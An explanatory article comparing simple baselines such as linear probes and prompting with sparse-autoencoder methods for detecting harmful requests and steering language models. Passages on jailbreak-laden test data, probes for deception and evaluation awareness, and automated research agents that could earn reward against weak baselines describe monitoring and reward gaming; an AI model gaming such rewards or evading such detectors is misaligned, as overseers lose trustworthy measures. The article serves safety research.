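# Simple baselines that matched or beat sophisticated alignment and interpretability methods

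## Baselines, the methods compared, and how a reward uses them

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend, and interpretability is the attempt to understand what goes on inside those systems. Both fields have produced elaborate methods, but on several tasks much simpler ones have done as well or better. For instance, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, detected harmful requests to a chatbot better than classifiers that used the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that takes a lot of compute to train.

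A baseline is the simpler or existing method whose score a new method must beat. In the DeepMind comparison, the probe was the baseline. Without it, the researchers would have had a sparse-autoencoder detector with a good score and little reason to doubt it. The choice of baseline matters more now that AI agents do some alignment research, because those agents try to raise a score, and someone has to decide which baseline it is measured from.

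### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long. These vectors are the model's activations. Most of the methods below work on the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation passed from one layer to the next.

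A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples, say harmful requests with the label 1 and harmless ones with the label 0. For an activation vector x it computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w · x multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the examples, where y is the true label. The loss is large when p is close to 1 for a harmless request or close to 0 for a harmful one. The user of the probe picks a threshold and flags every request whose p is above it.

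A request contains many tokens, each with its own activation vector, so a probe needs a way to reduce them to a single score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, average over all the tokens in their plain linear probe, while Smith and colleagues generally got the best results by taking the maximum. This choice can change which method wins. Either way, the probe takes little compute. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the monitored model already computes its activations when it processes the request, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

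There is an even simpler way to get a direction w, which needs no optimisation at all. Difference-in-means takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average activation of the negative ones:

w = mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻).

The detection score for a new activation is its dot product with w. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in models and steering models towards them, includes both this method and the trained probe.

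### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector of features f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = JumpReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + d

E and D are matrices of weights, c and d are constant vectors, and the JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training has fixed for that feature. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. The loss that training minimises has two parts:

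loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features in f).

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the number of features used at once, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Gemma Scope*, their public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Earlier SAEs penalised the sizes of the features instead.

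*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each feature has its own weight vector, much like w above, but the training procedure doesn't specify what the feature should detect. After training, a person or, more often, another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. An SAE probe is a classifier that uses one or a few of these features as input instead of the raw activations.

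Researchers hoped that SAE features would correspond to concepts the model actually uses. A classifier with only a handful of such features would be readable. It would also have less room to fit accidental patterns in the training examples than a probe with access to everything, so it ought to hold up better on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues chose their task partly because they thought this might give SAEs an edge.

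SAEs take a lot of resources to train. The Gemma Scope collection has more than 400 SAEs in its main release. Lieberum and colleagues trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, used over 20% of the computing power it took to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on 4,046 labelled examples. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, since researchers can train an SAE once and reuse it for any concept, whereas each new probe needs new labels. Still, an SAE should have some advantage over a probe to justify the extra resources, so a tie is a poor result for the SAE.

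### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

The same directions can change what a model does. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations, or edits them in some other way, while the model runs:

h → h + αw,

where h is the activation at some layer, w is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The model's own weights stay as they were. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gets w from just two prompts, one that stands for the wanted property (love, say) and one for its opposite (hate), by subtracting the activations of the second from those of the first. Other sources of w are difference-in-means, the weights of a linear probe and the dictionary directions of an SAE. A small α may have no visible effect. A large one tends to damage the text, so tests of steering have to check that the output is still fluent and still answers the question, as well as whether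 the concept turns up in it.

Steering competes with two older ways of controlling a model. One is prompting, which means writing the request in words. The other is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training and does alter its weights. Plain fine-tuning uses the ordinary next-word loss on examples that somebody has chosen:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | everything before it),

with the sum running over the tokens of the wanted answer. No part of this objective is specific to the task. That makes it a natural baseline for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers have designed many special training objectives for unlearning, and one can always ask whether ordinary training on well-chosen text, or simply an instruction to withhold the knowledge, would have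 done the same.

### Scores and unfamiliar data

Detection studies mostly report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, researchers can use it to compare two detectors before deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. But it doesn't show how well a detector performs at the single threshold an operator must choose in practice.

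A detector can also score well by picking up on an irrelevant feature of the data. If all the harmless examples are questions and all the harmful ones are commands, a detector of question marks will score well. Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, in which the data differ in kind from the training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to spot the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested them on French translations. Smith and colleagues reserved certain jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, for the final test.

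### What makes a baseline strong

A poorly tuned baseline is easy to beat. A fair comparison gives both methods the same labelled data, the same test and the same tuning budget, meaning the number of settings, runs and hours spent improving each one. Comparisons most often go wrong on the tuning budget, because researchers spend far more time on their own method than on the baseline, though I suspect they usually don't mean to be unfair.

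Kantamneni and colleagues put equal effort into every method by trying ten settings for each. They compared toolkits instead of single methods, to test whether a practitioner who already has five ordinary classifiers would do better with SAE probes as an extra option. For each data set, they picked the toolkit's best method on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes in the toolkit and once without. They kept validation and test data separate because someone who trains probes on dozens of SAEs and reports the best test score will find a winner by luck. A weak baseline also affected their own results. SAE probes won 19.6% of the time when they could use every token of a text and the baseline could use only the last one, but only 8.7% of the time once the baselines could use the whole text too.

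Extra tuning can also improve the more elaborate method. Jørgensen and Hansen selected SAE features with labelled data, set the steering strength separately for each feature, and got close to the benchmark's fine-tuning score, though still short of prompting. They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable complaint for someone studying how models represent concepts, but it carries little weight for someone who needs the model to behave differently. A baseline should be whatever a practitioner would otherwise use, and prompting is available and takes almost no effort.

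### Headroom, and why an agent's reward needs a baseline

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments. AARs can try far more methods than people have time to check by hand, so a program has to be able to compute a number that measures their progress. For this reason, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a research problem where a held-out test set measures how well a method worked.

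A raw score makes a poor reward. A score of 0.80 may be excellent on one benchmark and worse than doing nothing on another, and an agent could earn it by copying a known method. The usual remedy is to measure how much of the remaining room for improvement a method uses up:

headroom closed = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

A value of 1 means the method reaches the ceiling, 0 means it only matches the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse than the baseline. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses this formula with the untrained model's score as the baseline and the highest possible score as the ceiling. It combines several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that scores at or below the baseline on any benchmark gets zero overall. Wen and colleagues use a similar formula, in which 0 is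 the performance of the weak model that acts as teacher and 1 is that of a strong model trained on the correct answers.

Take an invented method that scores 0.80 where the ceiling is 1.0.

| Baseline score | Calculation | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.78 | 0.02 / 0.22 | about 9% |
| 0.82 | −0.02 / 0.18 | about −11% |

The method is identical in all three rows. If the reward starts at 0.60, an agent would get half the maximum reward for work that anyone who knew about the 0.82 baseline would discard. And if the 0.82 comes from a well-written prompt that nobody tested, no one could tell from the agent's score that a stronger baseline exists.

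The share of headroom closed also depends on the chosen ceiling. With a baseline of 0.60 and a realistic ceiling of 0.90, perhaps because some test labels are wrong, the same method closes 67% of the headroom. The measure is also noisier when the baseline is strong. If the baseline is 0.98 and the ceiling is 1.0, a chance change of 0.005 in the method's score moves the headroom closed by 25 percentage points, compared with just over one point when the baseline is 0.60. Rewards with strong baselines therefore need larger test sets or repeated runs.

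### The designs of study

How much a simple baseline's win means depends on the kind of test. Detection tests on labelled data can show which classifier ranks examples better and whether that ranking holds on different data, but they cannot show whether a method explains anything about the model. Steering and prompting need to be tested on generated text, which a grader, usually another language model, rates. If the grader is reliable, these tests show whether a method controls behaviour without ruining the answer.

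A model may still have the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so researchers train it a little more or question it in new ways to see whether the knowledge comes back. They also run control experiments in which they replace the component that is supposed to produce a method's score. They might use random directions instead of the discovered ones, an untrained network instead of the trained one, or the text alone instead of the activations. If the score barely changes, the component was not responsible for it.

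The experimental design closest to interpretability's ultimate purpose uses a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who do not know the behaviour try to find it with different tools. This can show whether an elaborate method uncovers something that nobody had labels for, a case where a linear probe cannot be trained.

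## Detection tests on labelled data: linear probes and sparse-autoencoder features

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to beat the linear probe on unfamiliar data. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and jailbreak phrasing, and that a good SAE would have a feature or a small group of features for each. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data because, unlike an SAE, it learns from labels.

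The labels recorded what the user wanted, so a harmful request was still labelled harmful if a jailbreak worked and the model complied. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team then made examples in both classes harder to classify. They attached jailbreaks to harmful requests, including role-play prompts and an odd-looking string produced by an optimisation algorithm. They also made harmful requests innocuous by changing the task, for example by asking how many words the text contained, or by putting the request in a list of instructions and telling the model to ignore that item. A detector that looked only for alarming words would misclassify these as harmful.

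The OOD set drew on other sources: harmful requests from AdvBench, an over-refusal benchmark of requests that sound toxic but are harmless, and an internal set of chat data. It also included two jailbreaks and two harmless rewordings that were not in the training data. The new rewordings asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words. When jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the OOD set. The team ran the probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where results were most reliable.

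A linear probe on the full activation vector (often called a dense probe) reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single feature from the original Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse and could not fit even the training data.

The team next tried probes with between 2 and 50 features. They picked the features either by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless examples or with a regression that penalises large weights, and both methods gave similar results. Five or more features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. But these probes did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set while the dense probe hardly changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

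Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on general text, so they might have lacked features specific to chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single feature then came close to the probe in some cases. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well, as did several variants, such as resetting some features before fine-tuning or adding the probe's training prompts to the mix.

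Finally, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. If the SAE had kept everything relevant, the two probes would have scored the same. The probe on the reconstruction scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the OOD set, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs. They mention that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

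### 113 tasks and four difficult conditions

Harmful intent might just be a bad task for SAEs, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player to deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

With plenty of balanced data, their selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly compared with a toolkit that had no SAE probes. It may seem odd that an extra option can do harm. The procedure selects on validation data, though, and sometimes an SAE probe looks best there and then does worse on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised by this result, because a good dense probe is easy to train when data are plentiful. They had hoped that SAEs would help in four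 harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- Unbalanced classes, with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted data, with test examples in another language, for instance, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

They compared the toolkits with and without SAE probes on scarce data and on unbalanced data. That procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for mislabelled data and shifted data they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. SAEs gave no average improvement in any of the four conditions, even though SAE probes were selected from the toolkit for up to 40 data sets in some settings.

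In the "living room" task, an SAE feature that a language model had described as detecting mentions of living rooms reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on the French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was always less active than in English, and in French it was not active at all. The description was accurate for the English texts that people would normally use to check it.

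They also tested whether descriptions of SAE features could improve the probes on shifted data. For three of the shifted tasks, they took the eight best features, had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by relevance from their descriptions, and dropped those whose link to the task looked accidental. Going from eight features to one raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. Those gains were much smaller than the drop in score from familiar to shifted data, so most of the drop came from relevant features that didn't generalise.

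Linear probes don't always generalise well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well dense probes and SAE features could detect from Gemma 2's activations whether a question is answerable. Dense probes did better when the training and test questions came from the same domain, but the performance of both methods varied a lot across domains.

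### Anthropic's slight advantage for SAEs

An earlier result favoured SAEs. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which reported on classifiers that Anthropic had trained to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and used SAEs whose training data included extra biology text. They presented the work as preliminary.

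The result depended on how they combined the tokens. On the synthetic test sets, the SAE classifiers matched or slightly beat classifiers on raw activations when they used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt (max-pooling). On human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better, and raw activations were slightly ahead in a run with Anthropic's larger Claude 3 Sonnet model. SAEs had their largest advantage on a test set of prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and in encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as letters and digits. The SAE classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, against 0.90 for raw activations.

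Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. Max-pooling makes sense for SAE features, since each is supposed to stand for something. The individual numbers in an activation vector usually have no meaning of their own, so taking the maximum of each one separately mixes unrelated tokens. They built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q).

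Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. Training learns both v, which serves as the ordinary probe direction, and q, which determines how much weight each token gets. This is the whole-text baseline that cut the win rate of max-pooled SAE probes by more than half. SAE probes that used only the last token had won on 2.2% of data sets. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

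This probably explains part of the Anthropic result, but it may not explain all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues could not rerun the comparison because they had no access to the biology prompts. Anthropic's SAEs also differed in having been trained on a lot of text from the domain they were tested on. The result of 0.96 against 0.90 is still the best published evidence here that SAE features can generalise better than raw activations on a safety task, but it comes from a single synthetic data set.

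### Lost information

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that defends SAEs for other purposes, attribute the SAE probes' weaker detection results to information lost by the SAE. The features are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain any information about the request that the activations lack, and they contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect.

A classifier with less information can still do better on unfamiliar data if the missing information was misleading, and this was the original hope for SAE probes. A linear classifier on SAE features can also separate activations in ways that no linear probe on x can, because the encoder sets small values to zero, which is a non-linear step.

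In Smith and colleagues' reconstruction test, the SAE kept nearly everything the probe needed on familiar test data, but the drop in the probe's performance was more than 20 times as large on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The discarded part of the activations therefore mattered mainly for generalisation, which does not follow from the general argument about lost information.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also found useful information in what the SAE discards. They trained a classifier on only the residual, the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activations. They didn't look into this further, but guessed that the SAE's training penalty had made every feature a little too small, which left a trace of each one in the residual.

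### Concepts that a few features don't capture

Smith and colleagues also considered what the SAE probes might have learned instead. These probes must have relied more than the dense probe on patterns that hold only in the familiar sources. They can't have merely overfitted to individual examples, since the larger SAE probes classified new examples from those sources almost perfectly. An SAE has features for accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones, and limiting a probe to a few features doesn't favour the meaningful ones. The dictionary may also lack some relevant directions. Others may have unreliable features, for instance because a feature for a general concept fails to activate whenever a more specific feature is active, a flaw known as absorption.

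The strongest potential objection to SAEs is that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. Whether a request counts as harmful depends on rules that people wrote and how labellers applied them, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to represent those rules compactly. A dense probe can add up weak evidence from thousands of activation values, which an SAE probe with five features can't do.

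In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a linear probe on Gemma 3 1B could tell prompts that looked like tests from prompts that looked like real use. No single SAE feature expressed what the probe had found, as none had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.20 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Many of the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt detected formatting. These results come from one small model.

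Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, went further in the discussion under the DeepMind post, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts, with nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is an interesting hypothesis but not really one about SAEs. He also argued that a linear probe used purely as a classifier is not an interpretability method, so its better performance should lower people's estimate of how much interpretability is needed in general.

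A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs have to be useful for something people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but thought the large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. I think both sides are right, but about different questions. Someone choosing a detector doesn't need to know whether the fault lies with the SAE or with the idea of sparse classification, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether SAEs decompose activations correctly.

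Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. The experiment in which o1 ranked the features was fairly close to this, with a language model instead of a person, and it produced only modest gains.

### Tests near their ceiling

The dense probe scored an AUROC of 0.999, so no other probe could beat it by more than 0.001. If half of the 3,850 OOD examples were harmful, ranking two harmful requests below every harmless one would lower a perfect AUROC to 0.999. Even a perfect SAE probe would have tied with the dense probe within the noise, so the DeepMind test could not show that SAEs generalise better, or rank any two strong methods against each other. It could show that SAEs generalise worse, and it did, because the SAE probes scored well below the dense probe.

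Part of the high score may come from the choice of data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3 8B to separate 300 AdvBench prompts from 300 Alpaca prompts. The two sets were easy to tell apart, even in versions of the model that differed in how safely they behaved. The paper cautions that this doesn't make the probe a detector of harm in any causal sense. Prompt sets written by different people differ in many ways besides harmfulness. The DeepMind team's disguises and rewordings made its task much harder than this one, but its data sets had similar origins.

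*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect harmful cases. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flagged cases that were harmful, were 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", use the same alarming words as harmful ones. He tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data, then applied the probes to OR-Bench, a benchmark of toxic requests and harmless requests that sound toxic.

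| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 29% |

The probes almost never flagged ordinary instructions, so they had learned something about harm, but much of what they had learned was how harmful a request sounds. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text scored within 0.03 of the weakest probe.

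The threshold did not transfer to a second dataset either. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but at that setting the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Tsatsos's work does not show that the DeepMind probe was a fluke, because the two setups differed. Tsatsos had about a ninth as much training data and used base models, which have had no chat training. He also compared harmless and toxic prompts from the same benchmark, which removes many of the accidental differences between sources. Still, the DeepMind probe's near-perfect score is specific to its combination of training data and test. Tsatsos did not test SAE probes. OR-Bench would be better than the DeepMind set for comparing them with dense probes, because either method could win there.

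### Attempts to reverse the result

The choice of layer may have favoured the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and SAEs might do better at another layer. Their selection method favoured the SAEs, because they chose which SAEs to use, and how many features, by average test score, which they admit leaks a little information. They also compared eight SAE designs from different years at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and the newer designs did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. A test that gives each method its own best layer is still needed, and should be feasible because Gemma Scope already has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 9B.

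The most thorough reply came from Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They argue that linear probes have a basic weakness too, which ordinary tests don't reveal. A model may represent far more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vector, a situation called superposition. In symbols,

y = Wz,

where y is the activation vector, z is a much longer list of concepts, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and the columns of W are the directions of the concepts. It is possible to recover z from y if few enough concepts are active, but usually not with a linear map. By their estimate, recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical model has around 4,000.

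The experiments used synthetic data with known W and z. In a simple version, concept 1 appears only with concept 2 in training and only with concept 3 in the test. A classifier for concept 1 can do well in training by tracking concept 2, but it then fails the test. An iterative algorithm that used the true W and searched for the best sparse z separately for each input was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. With up to 500 concepts, the algorithm reached 92% when it had to learn W from data, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it could no longer learn W well and did worse than the probe.

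SAE features also had no consistent advantage over raw activations here, at any size, and more training data did not help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced the encoder with the iterative algorithm, which made little difference. They concluded that the dictionary was the problem, because many of its directions were wrong.

On real activations the differences were small. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the iterative method with a learned dictionary had an average accuracy of 95.79%, the linear probe 95.62% and the SAE 94.63%. The iterative method therefore beat the linear probe by only 0.17 percentage points, and it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. The test data also resembled the training data, since no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text. So far, then, only synthetic data supports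 the claim that linear probes fail on new combinations. The SAE result agrees with the earlier studies, which used a different layer and model.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports a larger gain for a method based on SAE features. A probe on the activations of 50 selected features distinguished harmful prompts that Gemma 2 2B had refused from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.657. Adding information about how increasing or decreasing each feature's activation could change the model's behaviour raised the AUROC to 0.788, which is good evidence that this information helps. The simple baseline, a difference-in-means direction, scored 0.546, hardly better than guessing. Beating it is weak evidence of how the method would compare with a linear probe trained on the raw activations, the baseline that SAEs lost to in the other studies.

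### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In a detection test, the researcher names the concept beforehand and supplies labelled examples. Many methods do this well, and SAEs were compared with the best of them. (In *AxBench*, too, logistic regression and prompting beat SAEs at detecting concepts.) But sometimes the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher may know which headlines got the most clicks but not why. A linear probe can learn to predict the clicks, but its weights are thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret. With an SAE, the researcher can look for the features that best predict clicks, read their descriptions and perhaps discover that surprise matters. Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they cite some newer positive results on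 such tasks, particularly on cost.

When Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, they found one that detected question marks, which led them to discover that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. This also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same cue. The published comparison of SAE probes and linear probes therefore uses data that an SAE helped to clean.

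Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result on CoLA, a data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature seemed to detect bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. Three large language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and by majority vote about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. An SAE is trained without labels, so it doesn't learn the labellers' mistakes as a supervised probe does.

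In both studies, though, a simpler method could find much the same thing. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. In another data set, an SAE feature revealed that AI-written texts were more likely than human ones to end in a full stop. The researchers found the same cue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading the places where it scored highest. The SAE was more convenient because descriptions of its features were already on public websites. It can also separate several cues, while a probe has only one direction, so a stronger cue may hide a weaker one.

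Bricken and colleagues ran a more practical test of discovery, using an SAE to find weaknesses in their classifiers. They noticed a feature that fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, which the classifiers had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of harmlessness. They wrote three such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the raw-activation classifier and the SAE classifier classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. For comparison, they looked for weaknesses by reading the texts that most affected individual numbers in the raw activations. They found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. The SAE method clearly worked better, but the baseline was again weak, since individual activation numbers are hard to interpret. Reading the texts on which the whole probe scores highest, as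 Kantamneni and colleagues did, would have been a stronger comparison.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies between these two kinds of task, where people know what they want to remove but have no labelled data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography and has come to rely on gender. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to remove the gender information without gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

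## Tests on generated text: prompting and activation steering

A direction that detects a concept in a model's activations may fail to add that concept to the model's answers, so steering must be tested separately. Most earlier steering tests covered only a few methods on narrow tasks. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare many methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on hundreds of concepts.

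### How AxBench scores an answer

The concepts are short descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE features, listed on the public website Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions per layer for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, both chat models. The concepts include rental services and their equipment, biographical information about a person, and C++ syntax. Because every concept comes from an SAE feature that ought to represent it, one might expect this choice of concepts to favour the SAEs.

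The other methods need 144 labelled examples per concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote half of them by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The model under test wrote the other half by answering instructions without being given a concept to include. Each set cost less than one cent.

For the steering test, each method gets ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection for testing chat models, and the steered model writes up to 128 tokens in reply to each. GPT-4o mini then acts as judge. It gives every answer a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

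score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

The score is 3 divided by the sum of the grades' reciprocals, so it approaches zero as any one grade does, whatever the other two are. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. A weakly steered model compared evolution to children on a playground and then gave a textbook explanation. The judge gave it 2 for the instruction, 1 for fluency and 0 for the concept. The ordinary average is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. A prompted model got 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, so its score was 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

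This rule is strict because, with an ordinary average, a model that ignored the concept could still get two thirds of the marks by answering normally. The three questions are separate because when Wu and colleagues tried a single combined question, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. The fluency grade stops a model from scoring well with broken fragments that mention both the topic and the concept.

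Because many answers score zero, a low average doesn't mean every answer is slightly steered. An average of 0.165 could come from about one answer in nine scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero.

Despite its name, the instruction grade requires the judge to consider only whether the text is on topic, not how informative it is. An answer full of factual errors could get a 2, so AxBench can't show whether steering makes a model less accurate.

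### The prompt and the steering strength

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the steering prompts. They gave it a concept and asked for a prompt that would make the steered model include the concept in its answers, even where it seemed out of place, with examples if useful. The prompt for the positive-sentiments concept gave the example of answering a question about the weather by bringing up the joy of a sunny day. They used one prompt per concept, placed before each instruction, and describe no search over alternative wordings.

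The steering methods got more tuning at this stage. For each concept and each method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors on five of the ten instructions, picked the factor with the best overall score and reported its result on the other five. The steering strength α was the factor times the highest activation observed for the concept. A larger factor always lowered the instruction grade. In the earlier layers, the concept grade rose and then fell as the factor increased, while in the later layers it mostly kept rising. Some of the chosen factors were probably poor, because five instructions are few for choosing among 14 settings.

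### The scores

The comparison includes three methods not yet described: LoRA, LoReFT and ReFT-r1. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens in several layers. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction w for both detection and steering. Its detection score for a token is h · w, with negative values set to zero. During training, it adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the highest detection scores in the text. It minimises the ordinary next-word loss on answers that contain the concept, plus a penalty on the remaining detection scores.

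The table gives averages over the four places in the two models. Steering scores run from 0 to 2, and detection scores are AUROCs.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with feature selection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
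| Bag-of-words | – | 0.914 |

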